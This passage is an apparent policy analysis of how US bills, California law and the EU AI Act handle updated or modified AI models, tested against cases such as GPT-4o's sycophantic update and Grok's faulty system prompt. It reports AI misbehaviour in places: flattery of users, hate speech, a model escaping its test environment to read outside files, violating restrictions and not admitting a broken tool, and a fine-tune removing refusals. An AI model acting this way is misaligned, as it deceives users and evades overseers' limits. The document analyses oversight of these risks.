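S.5616 covers a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States". The sponsors presumably wanted to exclude models that Americans cannot use, but read literally, the condition also excludes any model that hasn't been released. On that reading, the bill would not require a developer to evaluate a model or notify anyone before the model's first release.

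These words fit an update much better, but only if the updated version counts as the same model. The public is already using the January version, so if the June version is the same model, it is accessible before the developer offers it to anyone. If the June version counts as a separate model, it is no more accessible before its release than any other unreleased model.

The literal reading could therefore require notices for updates but not for first releases, if offering the June version also counts as a new deployment of the old model. It could count as one if each release is a separate act. An official who wanted notices for updates could use this argument without claiming that the June version was a new model.

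A court would probably not read the clause so literally, because that would defeat the bill's main purpose. It could take "is accessible" to mean "will be accessible once deployed", or it could count the developer's American staff as users. Either reading would cover first releases, and the clause would then have little bearing on updates. It would still matter when access changes, since a large model sold only in Japan could become covered when its developer opened it to Americans, even with the same weights.

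### How much a little training can change

A compute threshold can identify important updates only if more training reliably produces a larger change. There was already good reason to doubt this in 2023, when *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues) reviewed ways of improving models after their initial training. The paper measured each improvement by how much more computation the developer would have needed to get the same result from a larger training run.

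For example, researchers fine-tuned a model named Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, using about 0.1 percent as much computation as its original training. It then beat GPT-3 on some factual and math tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. It showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Most of the methods in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original computation.

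These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results. The gains also apply to particular tests, whereas more training usually helps with a wide range of tasks. Still, the figures show that the fine-tuning in the first example, at half a percent of the original training, could matter a good deal.

Newer work on reasoning models also suggests that a relatively small amount of extra training can make a model much more capable. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the models learn to work through a problem at length before responding. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training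 computation. Part of the gain came from giving o1 more time to think.

Even the amount of extra training can be hard to establish. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a math competition from 10 to 71 percent. Epoch AI put the computation for this stage at 20 percent of pre-training, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75 percent. Under the 15 percent rule, this training would count under the first estimate but not the second. *The Art of Scaling* also found that different training methods reach different maximum performance, so two updates that use the same amount of computation may have quite different effects.

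A better model may take less computation than the one it replaces. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower total to reasoning training, which it estimates can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. It also says most of the best models since GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computation. Davidson and colleagues give 2 × 10^25 as a common estimate for GPT-4, so most of those models were probably below 6 × 10^25. Three days after Epoch's post, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938 with a higher threshold, 10^26.

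Epoch AI expected total training computation to start growing again, because developers had been increasing the computation for reasoning training so quickly that it would soon rival that for pre-training. If that happens, some updates will use enough computation to increase the total noticeably.

### Letting a model think longer

A developer can also improve a model by letting it use more computation each time it answers, which might only require changing a setting. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. Neither bill's threshold would count this extra computation, because both apply to training. S.2938 also refers to resources used to "run" models, but a system must still have been "trained using" those resources.

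Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's worry against published scores and found it somewhat overstated. To match the science score of models trained with ten times as much computation, the smaller models had to produce roughly 14 times as many tokens (pieces of text), about 1.6 million compared with 111,300. The gains from longer answers also leveled off, and models with more training scored higher at every answer length. So Ord's smaller model could make up some of the difference by thinking longer, but probably not all of it.

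Ruiloba Portilla's findings were less reassuring about developers training their next model on long, careful answers. The cost of running one set of tests had fallen by a factor of about 73 per year, which suggests that good training material is getting much cheaper to produce. His data could not show whether developers were already improving models repeatedly in this way. If they are, the third example could become common, with each new model trained on the last one's answers and possibly staying below the threshold.

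Counting the computation used for answers toward the threshold would create another difficulty because, as Ord points out, the law would then depend on how people use a model as well as on what the model is. The same weights could be above the threshold for a customer who paid for long answers and below it for everyone else.

### What defenders of the threshold reply

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that they are imprecise. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them "a sensible first step" for choosing which models to examine, and argues that a system without them would be too burdensome to be practical and would punish startups. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), developers can estimate computation before training and others can verify it afterwards.

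*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds are unlikely to stay useful for long. It notes that computation costs money, so developers have a reason to use less of it even without a law to avoid. GPT-5 seems to support this, although Epoch AI thinks the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most on computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) takes the middle position that thresholds are useful for finding models that may be highly capable but cannot govern what happens to them after training.

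Defenders of compute thresholds have a good case for using them to decide which models a law should cover, but thresholds are much less useful for deciding which updates need to be tested again. Once a model has passed 10^26 operations, further training can only raise its total. A version with a friendlier tone and one that has learned to plan chemistry experiments would both be above the threshold, so it would not help officials decide which to test first.

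## How other laws and bills define a changed model

California, the European Union and members of the House of Representatives have all written rules that senators could draw on for what a developer must do after changing a model. OpenAI, itself a developer, proposes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the government evaluate the most capable models before release, with "clear thresholds for when subsequent model versions require reevaluation", but it leaves policymakers to choose the thresholds.

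### California's SB 53 and SB 1047

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require anyone to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait after publishing it to deploy the model.

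The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a change is substantial enough to need a report. They must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer whose framework counts very few changes as substantial could therefore comply with the law and publish few reports. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so outsiders may never learn what they count as substantial.

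SB 53 is clearer about computation. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to update would therefore be covered, while its status under S.2938 is debatable. A company that downloads a covered model and adds a little training probably has no duties under SB 53, because they apply to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount of computation.

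SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate category called "covered model derivatives." It included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and moderately fine-tuned copies. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm, even when someone else had made them. But if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning would have become its developer.

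### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model later. Two documents from July 2025 explain what happens when such a model changes.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include new capabilities from further training, access to more tools, more computation per answer,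 a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident.

This covers most of the updates that a compute threshold misses. If the homework helper's developer switched on web search, it would have to check whether its earlier reasoning about risk still held, regardless of the size of the last training run. When a developer makes a deliberate change that requires updating the report, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed model, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

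The developer makes the first judgment here too, and much depends on the meaning of "materially". But the Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed, so a developer that considered each of its changes minor would still have to look at them together twice a year.

The other document, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, deals mainly with changes by other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training computation becomes a provider with its own duties. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is roughly 6.7 × 10^25. The company that fine-tuned a model on doctors' notes would use far less.

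A modifier often can't know how much computation the original took. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the modifier's threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is 20 times lower than the threshold that would apply if the modifier knew the true figure. The Commission's one-third fraction is more than twice the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. However, the Commission uses its fraction to determine who has duties, while they proposed theirs to determine which training counts toward a total.

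When the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. Under S.5616, that could mean the developer doesn't have to send another notice. In the EU, the duty to update the report still applies, because it depends on the risk and not on whether the version counts as new.

The AI Act also defines "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. Such a change can require a new assessment, so providers have a reason to describe likely changes in advance. This approach could also work for routine updates to a chatbot, but it would work less well for abilities that the developer discovers only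 after training.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill borrows a good deal from SB 53. Like SB 53, it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer would publish a transparency report before or while deploying a model that "is new or includes a substantial modification". The report would describe the modification and give the results of any risk assessment.

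Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. None of these needs any training, so the definition would cover OpenAI's 2023 plugins, for instance, if they made such an assessment necessary.

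Retraining may not count as a change under the bill's definition. If a developer fine-tunes its model on chemistry papers and offers it to the same forty university labs in the same way, it has changed the model but arguably not how it deploys the model. Officials would have to argue that the fine-tuned version is "new", a word the bill doesn't define. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this gap, and a few extra words would close it. The definition is also slightly circular, since a developer has to know something about the risk of a change before it can tell whether the change requires a risk assessment.

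A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations with criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers would still describe their own process in a published framework, as in California, but the regulations would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. The criteria would have to stay within the bill's definition, so officials might not be able to extend them to retraining.

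The bill adds further checks for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its safety practices were adequate. These assessments work on several triggers at once:

- The organization would report at least every six months, whether or not anything had changed.
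- The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a substantial modification.
- The organization would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information, emerging capabilities or "material changes to a frontier model" had made its earlier findings invalid.

The last of these lets an outsider with access to the developer's records and staff make the judgment. It also doesn't depend on the definition of substantial modification, so it could cover the retrained chemistry model. "Material changes" has no definition either, but this matters less because the trigger for the report is the organization's conclusion that its old findings no longer hold. The developer would have seven days to explain to the organization how it planned to address the problem. It could keep offering the model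 in the meantime, unless the government issued an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act's most thorough rule on changed models applies to emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging with another model, pruning (removing some of the weights) or quantizing (storing the weights less precisely). It would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, which would include many distilled models.

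Under S.5616, a developer could retrain a prohibited model for a month and argue that it was now a different model. The House bill rules out that argument, so the developer would have to apply to the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary would answer within 14 days, compared with up to 90 for a rereview under S.5616. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

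The rule on modified models doesn't cover everyone who might modify one. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order and fine-tuned them independently could probably continue, unless the Secretary could issue a separate order against that person as a frontier developer. It isn't clear that someone who did only the final part of the training would qualify as one. SB 53 defines a developer more carefully on this point.

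The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If training became more efficient, more capable successors could fall below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as transparency about catastrophic risk. That might override SB 53's rule on modified versions, though California could reply that a law already in force isn't new. This provision may change. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only less stringent state laws. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her coauthor, had not yet agreed to the changes.

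### The Senate proposals of 2026

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (listed by PolicyRisk as S.5061). The bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. It has no compute threshold. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests for deciding which abilities qualify, and would reassess them periodically.

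The words "could be modified" bring future updates into the definition from the start. A model that can't yet find serious security flaws but could learn to with some fine-tuning would already be covered, so its developer could not avoid the law by adding the ability after release. But the bill does not limit how much modification to assume, and many ordinary models could become dangerous with enough further training.

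Warner's bill would require the provider of a covered model to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The provider would also have to enter the model in a NIST registry. The part of the bill that creates these duties has no rule for later versions, so it is unclear whether "introduces" covers every version or only the first, as with "release" in the April 2024 framework. If it covers every version, an urgent repair would have to wait three weeks, but if it covers only the first, the NSA might never see the version people use. NIST could perhaps require providers to update their registry entries under its power to set rules for other purposes it considers necessary, but that would not give the NSA access to the updated model.

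The penalty provisions fit updates somewhat better. Before suing a provider that had skipped the NSA step, the Attorney General would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. If each version counts as a separate model, a provider that had released an update too soon could return to the old version, provide access to the new one and avoid the fine, which starts at $100,000 a day.

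Warner has also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents the bill as part of a push for stronger federal oversight but does not specify what a developer would have to do after changing a model.

The bill that would let the federal government block models is known only from press reports. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September, and Stan wrote on September 14 that nobody had published its text. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its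 products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

If those accounts are right, the draft's duty to take reasonable care would probably continue for as long as a developer offered the model, so one that loosened a filter might have to justify the looser version. The draft's power to block a "release" would raise the familiar question of whether an update counts as a release.

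Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, published a framework on October 7. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework calls for continuous testing by the government and independent experts, and for independent audits before a developer releases a covered model. The word "continuous" suggests that testing would go on after release. As with the senators' earlier frameworks, a bill would have to settle how often officials tested and what they could do about a bad result.

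Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September, a pair of companion bills to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version as covering systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. On that description, the pause forbids even small changes, so it needs no test for a substantial change. It might also forbid retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault, unless the bill has an exception that the article doesn't mention.

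### Which triggers would fit the two Senate bills

| Trigger | Example | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | More than a third of the original training (EU guidelines) | The company modifying the model |
| Changed capability | New abilities from training or tools (EU Code of Practice) | The developer |
| Changed risk | Earlier findings no longer hold (FRONTIER Act) | An outside verifier |
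| Developer's own judgment | "Substantially modified version" (SB 53) | The developer |
| Calendar | Every six months (EU Code, FRONTIER Act) | Nobody needs to judge the change |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of substantial modification adds another kind, a change in how the developer deploys the model.

The easiest trigger to add to S.5616 would be one based on changed risk, much like the CFIUS law's clause on changes in an investor's rights. Congress would only have to extend the bill's evaluation and notice requirements to changed versions of a model that might materially increase the risks the bill already covers. The Under Secretary's regulations could define a material increase.

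Borrowing California's wording would take even less drafting, but it would work poorly in S.5616 if developers set their own criteria for a substantial change. A California developer that declares a substantial change has to publish a report. Under S.5616, officials would then have 90 days to review the version and could prohibit it, so developers would have a much stronger reason to call their changes minor. The Under Secretary's regulations would need to set the criteria, as under the FRONTIER Act.

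A rule based on added computation would be easiest for developers to apply, but it would not cover new tools, loosened filters or most fine-tuning.

A fixed testing schedule would require the least change to S.2938. Congress could amend section 5 to make the Department of Energy repeat its tests at least every six months while a model remains in use, without defining a substantial change. If Congress instead tied new tests to the phrase "substantially modifies", which the bill uses but doesn't define, companies would have to guess when the tests were due.

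Even with regular testing, a developer could release a risky update the day after a test, and the department might not examine it for almost six months unless the Secretary asked about it sooner.

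## Five updates tested against the texts

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each changed widely used AI systems in ways that test the four documents. This section applies each document as if it had been law at the time and its start date did not exempt the model. The result for each update is "stated" if the document's words settle it, "inferred" if one reading is clearly better than the others, or "undefined" if the text gives no real way to choose.

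For each of the five updates, the April 2024 framework and both bills require no license, evaluation, notice or federal test if the updated model is still at or below 10^26 operations, because their definitions exclude it.

### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had changed the weights through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training. Among other changes, it had begun rewarding the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

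Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of math, coding and chat, safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and a trial with a small number of customers, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the version based on the trial. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

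OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training computation. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, based on the model's test scores. On models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5. The true figure would have to be about 2.6 times the estimate for GPT-4o to cross the threshold. The model probably falls outside the April 2024 framework and both bills, but this can't be confirmed without OpenAI's figures.

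The 2023 framework, which names the older GPT-4, very likely covers GPT-4o. OpenAI would probably need no new license but would have to test the update under its own program. OpenAI did test it, so the framework might have made little difference. The framework does not specify whether flattery counts as an "adverse incident" that the company must report.

If GPT-4o is above the threshold after all, the April 2024 framework does not specify whether the update needed a license. Flattery could not have been a reason to refuse one, because it is not among the four threats the evaluation covers. By inference, S.5616 would probably not have required a new evaluation or notice, because OpenAI had already released several major updates under the same name and this one looks like the same "type of" model. The bill's evaluation would not have tested for flattery either.

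S.2938 would require OpenAI to keep taking part in federal testing, but it doesn't specify whether the update would need its own test. Its tests were the most likely of any document's to detect the update's excessive flattery. The incidents they cover include any "loss-of-control scenario", and one kind is a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, so the April version arguably qualifies, although the senators surely had more serious behavior in mind.

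OpenAI afterwards promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. In August 2026, it published a separate safety document for an update to its GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover most use, and abilities at the highest. Neither bill would have required OpenAI to publish the document.

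### Grok's instructions change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI rewrote Grok's published system prompt. The new instructions told the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

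At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to the software around Grok added old instructions by mistake. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines xAI blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

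xAI said that it normally tests changes to the chatbot before releasing them, but it described no test of this one. It found the faulty lines afterwards by experimenting with the instructions, and then deleted them. It also took steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to CBS News, which means that xAI changed a safeguard as well as the prompt.

xAI traced the episode to the accidental instructions alone. The timing fits, but the company had deliberately pushed Grok in a similar direction a few days earlier, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects. For the four documents it makes little difference, because neither change touched the weights.

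CBS News identified the model as Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI rates this estimate as high-precision, so all four documents probably cover the model. If the true figure were a fifth of the estimate, only the 2023 framework would cover it.

Under the 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office, xAI would keep its company license and probably have to record the incident, though both points are inferences. The framework does not specify whether "pre-deployment testing" covers a new system prompt. It would let people sue over "cognizable harms", meaning injuries that a court recognizes, but a post that merely disgusts readers may not qualify.

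The April 2024 framework and S.5616 would probably have required nothing, since xAI offered the same weights to the same public. Under S.2938, xAI would have had to keep taking part in the program, and the Secretary of Energy could probably have requested the system prompt. Officials would have needed to ask within those 16 hours to see the faulty version in use.

It is harder to say whether this was a loss-of-control scenario under S.2938. A system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" qualifies, but Grok was following its instructions, which were themselves mistaken. Officials would have a stronger argument that the chatbot had gone beyond the scope its designers intended.

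Other evidence suggests that prompt changes are worth a regulator's attention. The Decoder reported that the New York Times put a set of questions to Grok under different instructions, and that by July 11 the answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. The effect was limited, since answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A few days later, xAI used prompts to repair the newer Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In a blog post, software developer Willison (2025) pointed out an added line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

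By June 2026, xAI had a written framework that applies its risk process to different versions of a model, before and after deployment (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and allows for smaller evaluations at certain trigger points.

### One set of weights, two Claude models

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one new model "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users, at first only certain American organizations.

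Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some help from outside evaluators. It used Mythos to measure what the model could do and Fable to measure what ordinary users would encounter. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model also had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released.

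Anthropic found no critical way around Fable's safeguards. One external tester saw Mythos exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

There appears to be no published figure for the model's training computation. If training took 10^26 operations or fewer, only the 2023 framework applies. On the most natural reading of that framework, Anthropic would need no new license but would have to test the new model. The text does not specify whether a register of models would list the two models together or separately.

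If the model is above the threshold, the April 2024 framework would almost certainly require a license, since Anthropic itself calls it a new model. The tiers seem to suit this release, with Mythos for vetted customers and Fable for wider use, but the senators wanted each model's risk to determine its tier, and here the same model would belong in two. That is possible only if officials count the filters as part of what they are licensing, and the framework leaves that undefined.

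S.5616 would probably require an evaluation and a notice, again because the model is new. Anthropic's findings suggest the model would score well above the bill's baseline. The outcome would therefore depend on the safeguards, which differ between the configurations. If the Under Secretary found Fable's safeguards adequate but Mythos's too weak, it is unclear from the bill whether a ban on Mythos would also take Fable off the market.

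Under S.2938, Anthropic would keep taking part in the program. The bill's definition of an AI system could cover the pair as one model or as two programs, so it is unclear whether the Department of Energy would have to test both.

Anthropic also planned to loosen some of Mythos's safeguards after launch. Vetted users had access to looser safeguards for the life sciences from the start, and would get looser ones for cybersecurity "in the near future". This change would leave the weights the same and the users would still be vetted, so the April framework probably requires no new license and S.5616 probably no new notice. Both conclusions are inferences, and they are concerning for a model with record cyber abilities. S.2938 would let officials ask about the change if they knew of it.

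### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, published on September 29, 2026, calls the model "an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol", the company's mid-priced model. That could mean more training on the old weights or an entirely new model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Sol was itself very recent. OpenAI claims the new version nearly matches its best model, GPT-6 Astra, at coding, using a computer and professional work, for a fifth of the price. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI first offered the new version to developers and to paying users of two ChatGPT products, but not in the ordinary chat window.

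Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes some of OpenAI's safety results. In difficult tests, GPT-6.1 Sol violated explicit restrictions, caused unauthorized outcomes and failed to admit that a search tool was broken less often than GPT-6 Sol did. OpenAI saw no attempts by either version to get around an automated safety reviewer. These are OpenAI's own claims, and none of the early coverage reports an incident after launch.

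OpenAI does not appear to have published the training computation for this model either. Epoch AI had predicted that the company's GPT-6 flagship would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. That prediction is weak evidence that Sol reached 10^26, because a model could exceed GPT-4.5's total and still fall short, and because Sol is not the flagship. Sol's low price suggests it is smaller than Astra.

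Below the threshold, only the 2023 framework would impose a duty, and it would probably require testing but no new license. OpenAI might still have to take part in the S.2938 program because of Astra, but the Secretary would have no clear right to the weights of a Sol model the bill did not cover.

If the model were above the threshold, the April 2024 framework would most likely require a new license, because launching a numbered model under its own price list is a release in any ordinary sense. Under S.5616, it is undefined whether OpenAI had to send a notice, since the new number suggests a new model but the word "upgrade" suggests an improved old one. Under S.2938, OpenAI would have to keep taking part, but it is undefined whether the version needed a new test.

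### A fine-tuned copy of an open model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. The largest downloadable model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Llama 3.1-405B, took 3.8 × 10^25, though newer ones may have come closer. A small company makes writing software for crime novelists, who complain that the model won't discuss poisons. The company fine-tunes it for a few hours until it stops refusing, checks that the prose is still good, and posts the new weights for anyone to download. A month later, a researcher shows that the new version gives real help with nerve agents.

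The 2023 framework does not specify whether this company would have to register, but a victim could sue it over a recognized harm either way. Under the April 2024 framework, the fine-tuned version is probably still a frontier model, but the framework does not specify whether the company needs its own license. The company could argue that the original developer's license for open-source deployment allowed anyone to share the model, including in altered form. Officials would reply that they had approved a model with its refusals intact.

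S.5616 gives the clearest answer of the four. Under the bill, the company is a developer because it fine-tuned a covered model, and posting the weights is deployment, so it needs an evaluation and a notice. It has never sent a notice, so it cannot rely on the argument that its version is the same model as the original. Here the bill is stricter with a newcomer than with a developer updating its own product. The company might struggle to complete an evaluation that covers the types of data used in training, because it may not know what the original developer used.

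Under S.2938, the company has to take part in federal testing only if removing the refusals with a few hours of training "substantially modifies" the model, a phrase the bill does not define.

### What each document would have required

For a model above the threshold, only one answer about new licenses, evaluations or notices is explicit in the texts, and it concerns the invented case.

| Update | Above 10^26? | 2023 framework | April 2024 framework, if above | S.5616, if above | S.2938, if above |
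|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Probably not | No new license, but a test: inferred | New license: undefined | No new evaluation or notice: inferred | Keep taking part: stated. New test: undefined |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Probably | No new license: inferred. Test: undefined | No new license: inferred | No new evaluation or notice: inferred | Keep taking part: stated. Supply the prompt on request: inferred |
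| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unpublished | No new license, but a test: inferred. One register entry or two: undefined | License: inferred. Two tiers for the same weights: undefined | Evaluation and notice: inferred. One set or two: undefined | Keep taking part: stated. Tests of both: undefined |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unpublished | No new license, but a test: inferred | New license: inferred | Evaluation and notice: undefined | Keep taking part: stated. New test: undefined |
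| Fine-tuned open model | Yes, by assumption | Registration by the second company: undefined | License for the second company: undefined | Evaluation and notice by the second company: stated | Taking part by the second company: undefined |

### Gaps that the cases expose

The GPT-4o and Grok updates both caused public trouble. Even a perfect definition of "new model" would not have helped under S.5616 or the April framework, because officials could have reviewed every version and still had no power to object to flattery or hate speech. The same limit might have mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI abandoned the day before it launched GPT-6.1 Sol. Hindustan Times, citing AFP, reports that Astra often ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably in testing. Under S.5616, officials could have prohibited it only if that behavior created one of the risks the bill covers.

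The Grok case also shows that a developer can update its system without knowing it. xAI learned about the added instructions from Grok's posts, so it couldn't have sent a notice before they were deployed. Only a duty that begins after the fact, such as incident reporting, would fit a change like this. Of the four documents, only the 2023 framework includes such a duty.

The frameworks are as hard to apply to OpenAI's repairs of GPT-4o as to the faulty version. OpenAI made three changes within five days: it released new weights, patched the system prompt on Sunday night, and restored the old weights. If every changed version needed a license under the April framework, the patch would have had to wait for one. The old version would already have had a license, but the framework doesn't specify whether a license remains valid after the developer replaces the licensed version. Under S.5616, restoring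 a version that officials had not prohibited probably requires nothing new.

Under S.5616, much could depend on what a company calls its release. In September, Anthropic called its 5.1 release a new model and OpenAI called its own an upgrade, though each was a numbered successor to a recent model and neither company seems to have published how much training it added. A developer that wanted to avoid sending a notice would have good reason to call its release an upgrade.

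Anthropic vets direct users of Mythos 5.1, but the model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, which is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. A license for "vetted customers" under the April framework might forbid that product, or might treat it as a separate and safer system. The senators described how widely a developer could share a model, but not a product that runs on one.

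## Should every update need approval?

No government official examined OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o or xAI's accidental change to Grok before they reached the public. The government could respond by requiring its approval for every changed version, so that permission to release a chatbot's January version would not cover its June version.

### The case for renewed approval

The argument for requiring approval of every update is that officials approve a model based on evidence about one version. An update can give the model dangerous new abilities or weaken its safeguards, so the old evidence no longer supports the approval and the developer should have to apply again.

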